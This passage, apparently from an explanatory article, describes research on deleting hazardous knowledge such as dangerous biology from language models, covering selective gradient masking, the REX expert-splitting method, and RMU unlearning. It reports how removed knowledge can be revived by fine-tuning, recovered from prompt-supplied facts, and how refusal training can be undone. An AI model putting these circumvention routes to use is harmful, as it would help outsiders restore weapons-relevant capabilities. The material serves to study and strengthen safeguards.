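At the end, the developer sets D to zero. Because the developer chose these weights in advance, there is no need for the search that B-TAP performs. The developer can also keep a copy of the model with D intact for trusted users, such as researchers working on defences against disease.

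In practice, D does much of the learning from mislabelled dangerous documents, though the third rule means they could also teach R what only D should know. Once D has begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject produces much larger updates in D than other text does. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When they left 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the deletion, it knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of that amount. With filtering, by contrast, the model learns as much from each token the filter misses as it would from any other training text.

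This leakage decreased as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights. That is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. It was worse at biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and worse than one trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. But it kept more knowledge of the other three subjects than that last model did.

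To test how well the removal lasted, the researchers retrained each model on a mixture that was half biology and counted the biology tokens it needed to match a model that had never lost the subject. The model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method, needed 13 million. The model trained with selective gradient masking needed 92 million, seven times as many as the RMU model and the same as the strictly filtered model. The more lightly filtered model needed 85 million. Relearning after masking also took far more data than the 30 examples that revived a pruned model's harmful answers, although the two experiments tested different abilities in very different models.

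With this method, a developer would need about 5 or 6 percent more computing power to reach the same general performance. The slight loss in general performance might also have slowed the relearning, so Shilov and colleagues compared their model with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same general level. In the later stages, their model relearned biology at about the same rate as the lightly filtered one. They note that their models were too small for direct tests of dangerous capabilities, so they measured only how well each model predicted text.

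### Moving knowledge after pretraining

Selective gradient masking has to start at the beginning of pretraining, so it can't be used on existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to trained mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

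The method, REX, adds new experts to hold the dangerous knowledge. Each starts as a copy of an existing expert that the router chooses more often for dangerous text than for ordinary text. For example, an expert that handles 12 percent of dangerous tokens and 2 percent of ordinary ones is a better candidate than one that handles 30 and 28 percent, because the difference is 10 points rather than 2.

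REX then weakens the experts it copied and continues training under rules much like those of selective gradient masking. Dangerous text updates only the new experts, and ordinary text updates only the old ones. Additional penalties train the router to send the two kinds of text to different experts. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to remove any remaining dangerous knowledge.

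Jin and colleagues tested REX on three models, all much larger than those in the earlier study. In the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points, while a general-knowledge score changed by less than 3 points. Guessing on the biology test would give 25 percent. Further fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised accuracy from 32.4 to 42.8 percent. With the best of nine unlearning methods, it rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, close to the original model's 83.2.

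The comparison is less favourable to REX than it looks. In the procedure Jin and colleagues describe, the developer restores the dangerous experts before further fine-tuning and removes them again before release. The experts can then absorb dangerous knowledge that the training would otherwise revive in the rest of the model. This helps a developer, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so their fine-tuning would act directly on the remaining weights. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about deliberate retraining by outsiders, which is the main worry with public weights. The training was also ordinary fine-tuning, not an attempt to recover the knowledge.

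Shilov and colleagues point out that even after dangerous knowledge is completely removed from a model, the model may still use it when someone supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found this weakness in models trained on filtered data. Shilov and colleagues therefore see removal as one layer of protection among several.

These methods also suit some harms better than others. Making a biological weapon takes specialised facts that a developer can try to isolate or leave out. Writing hate speech or a threatening message takes little beyond ordinary language and some knowledge of people, which a useful model needs. For those harms, a developer still has to rely on refusal training, which a small amount of fine-tuning can undo.
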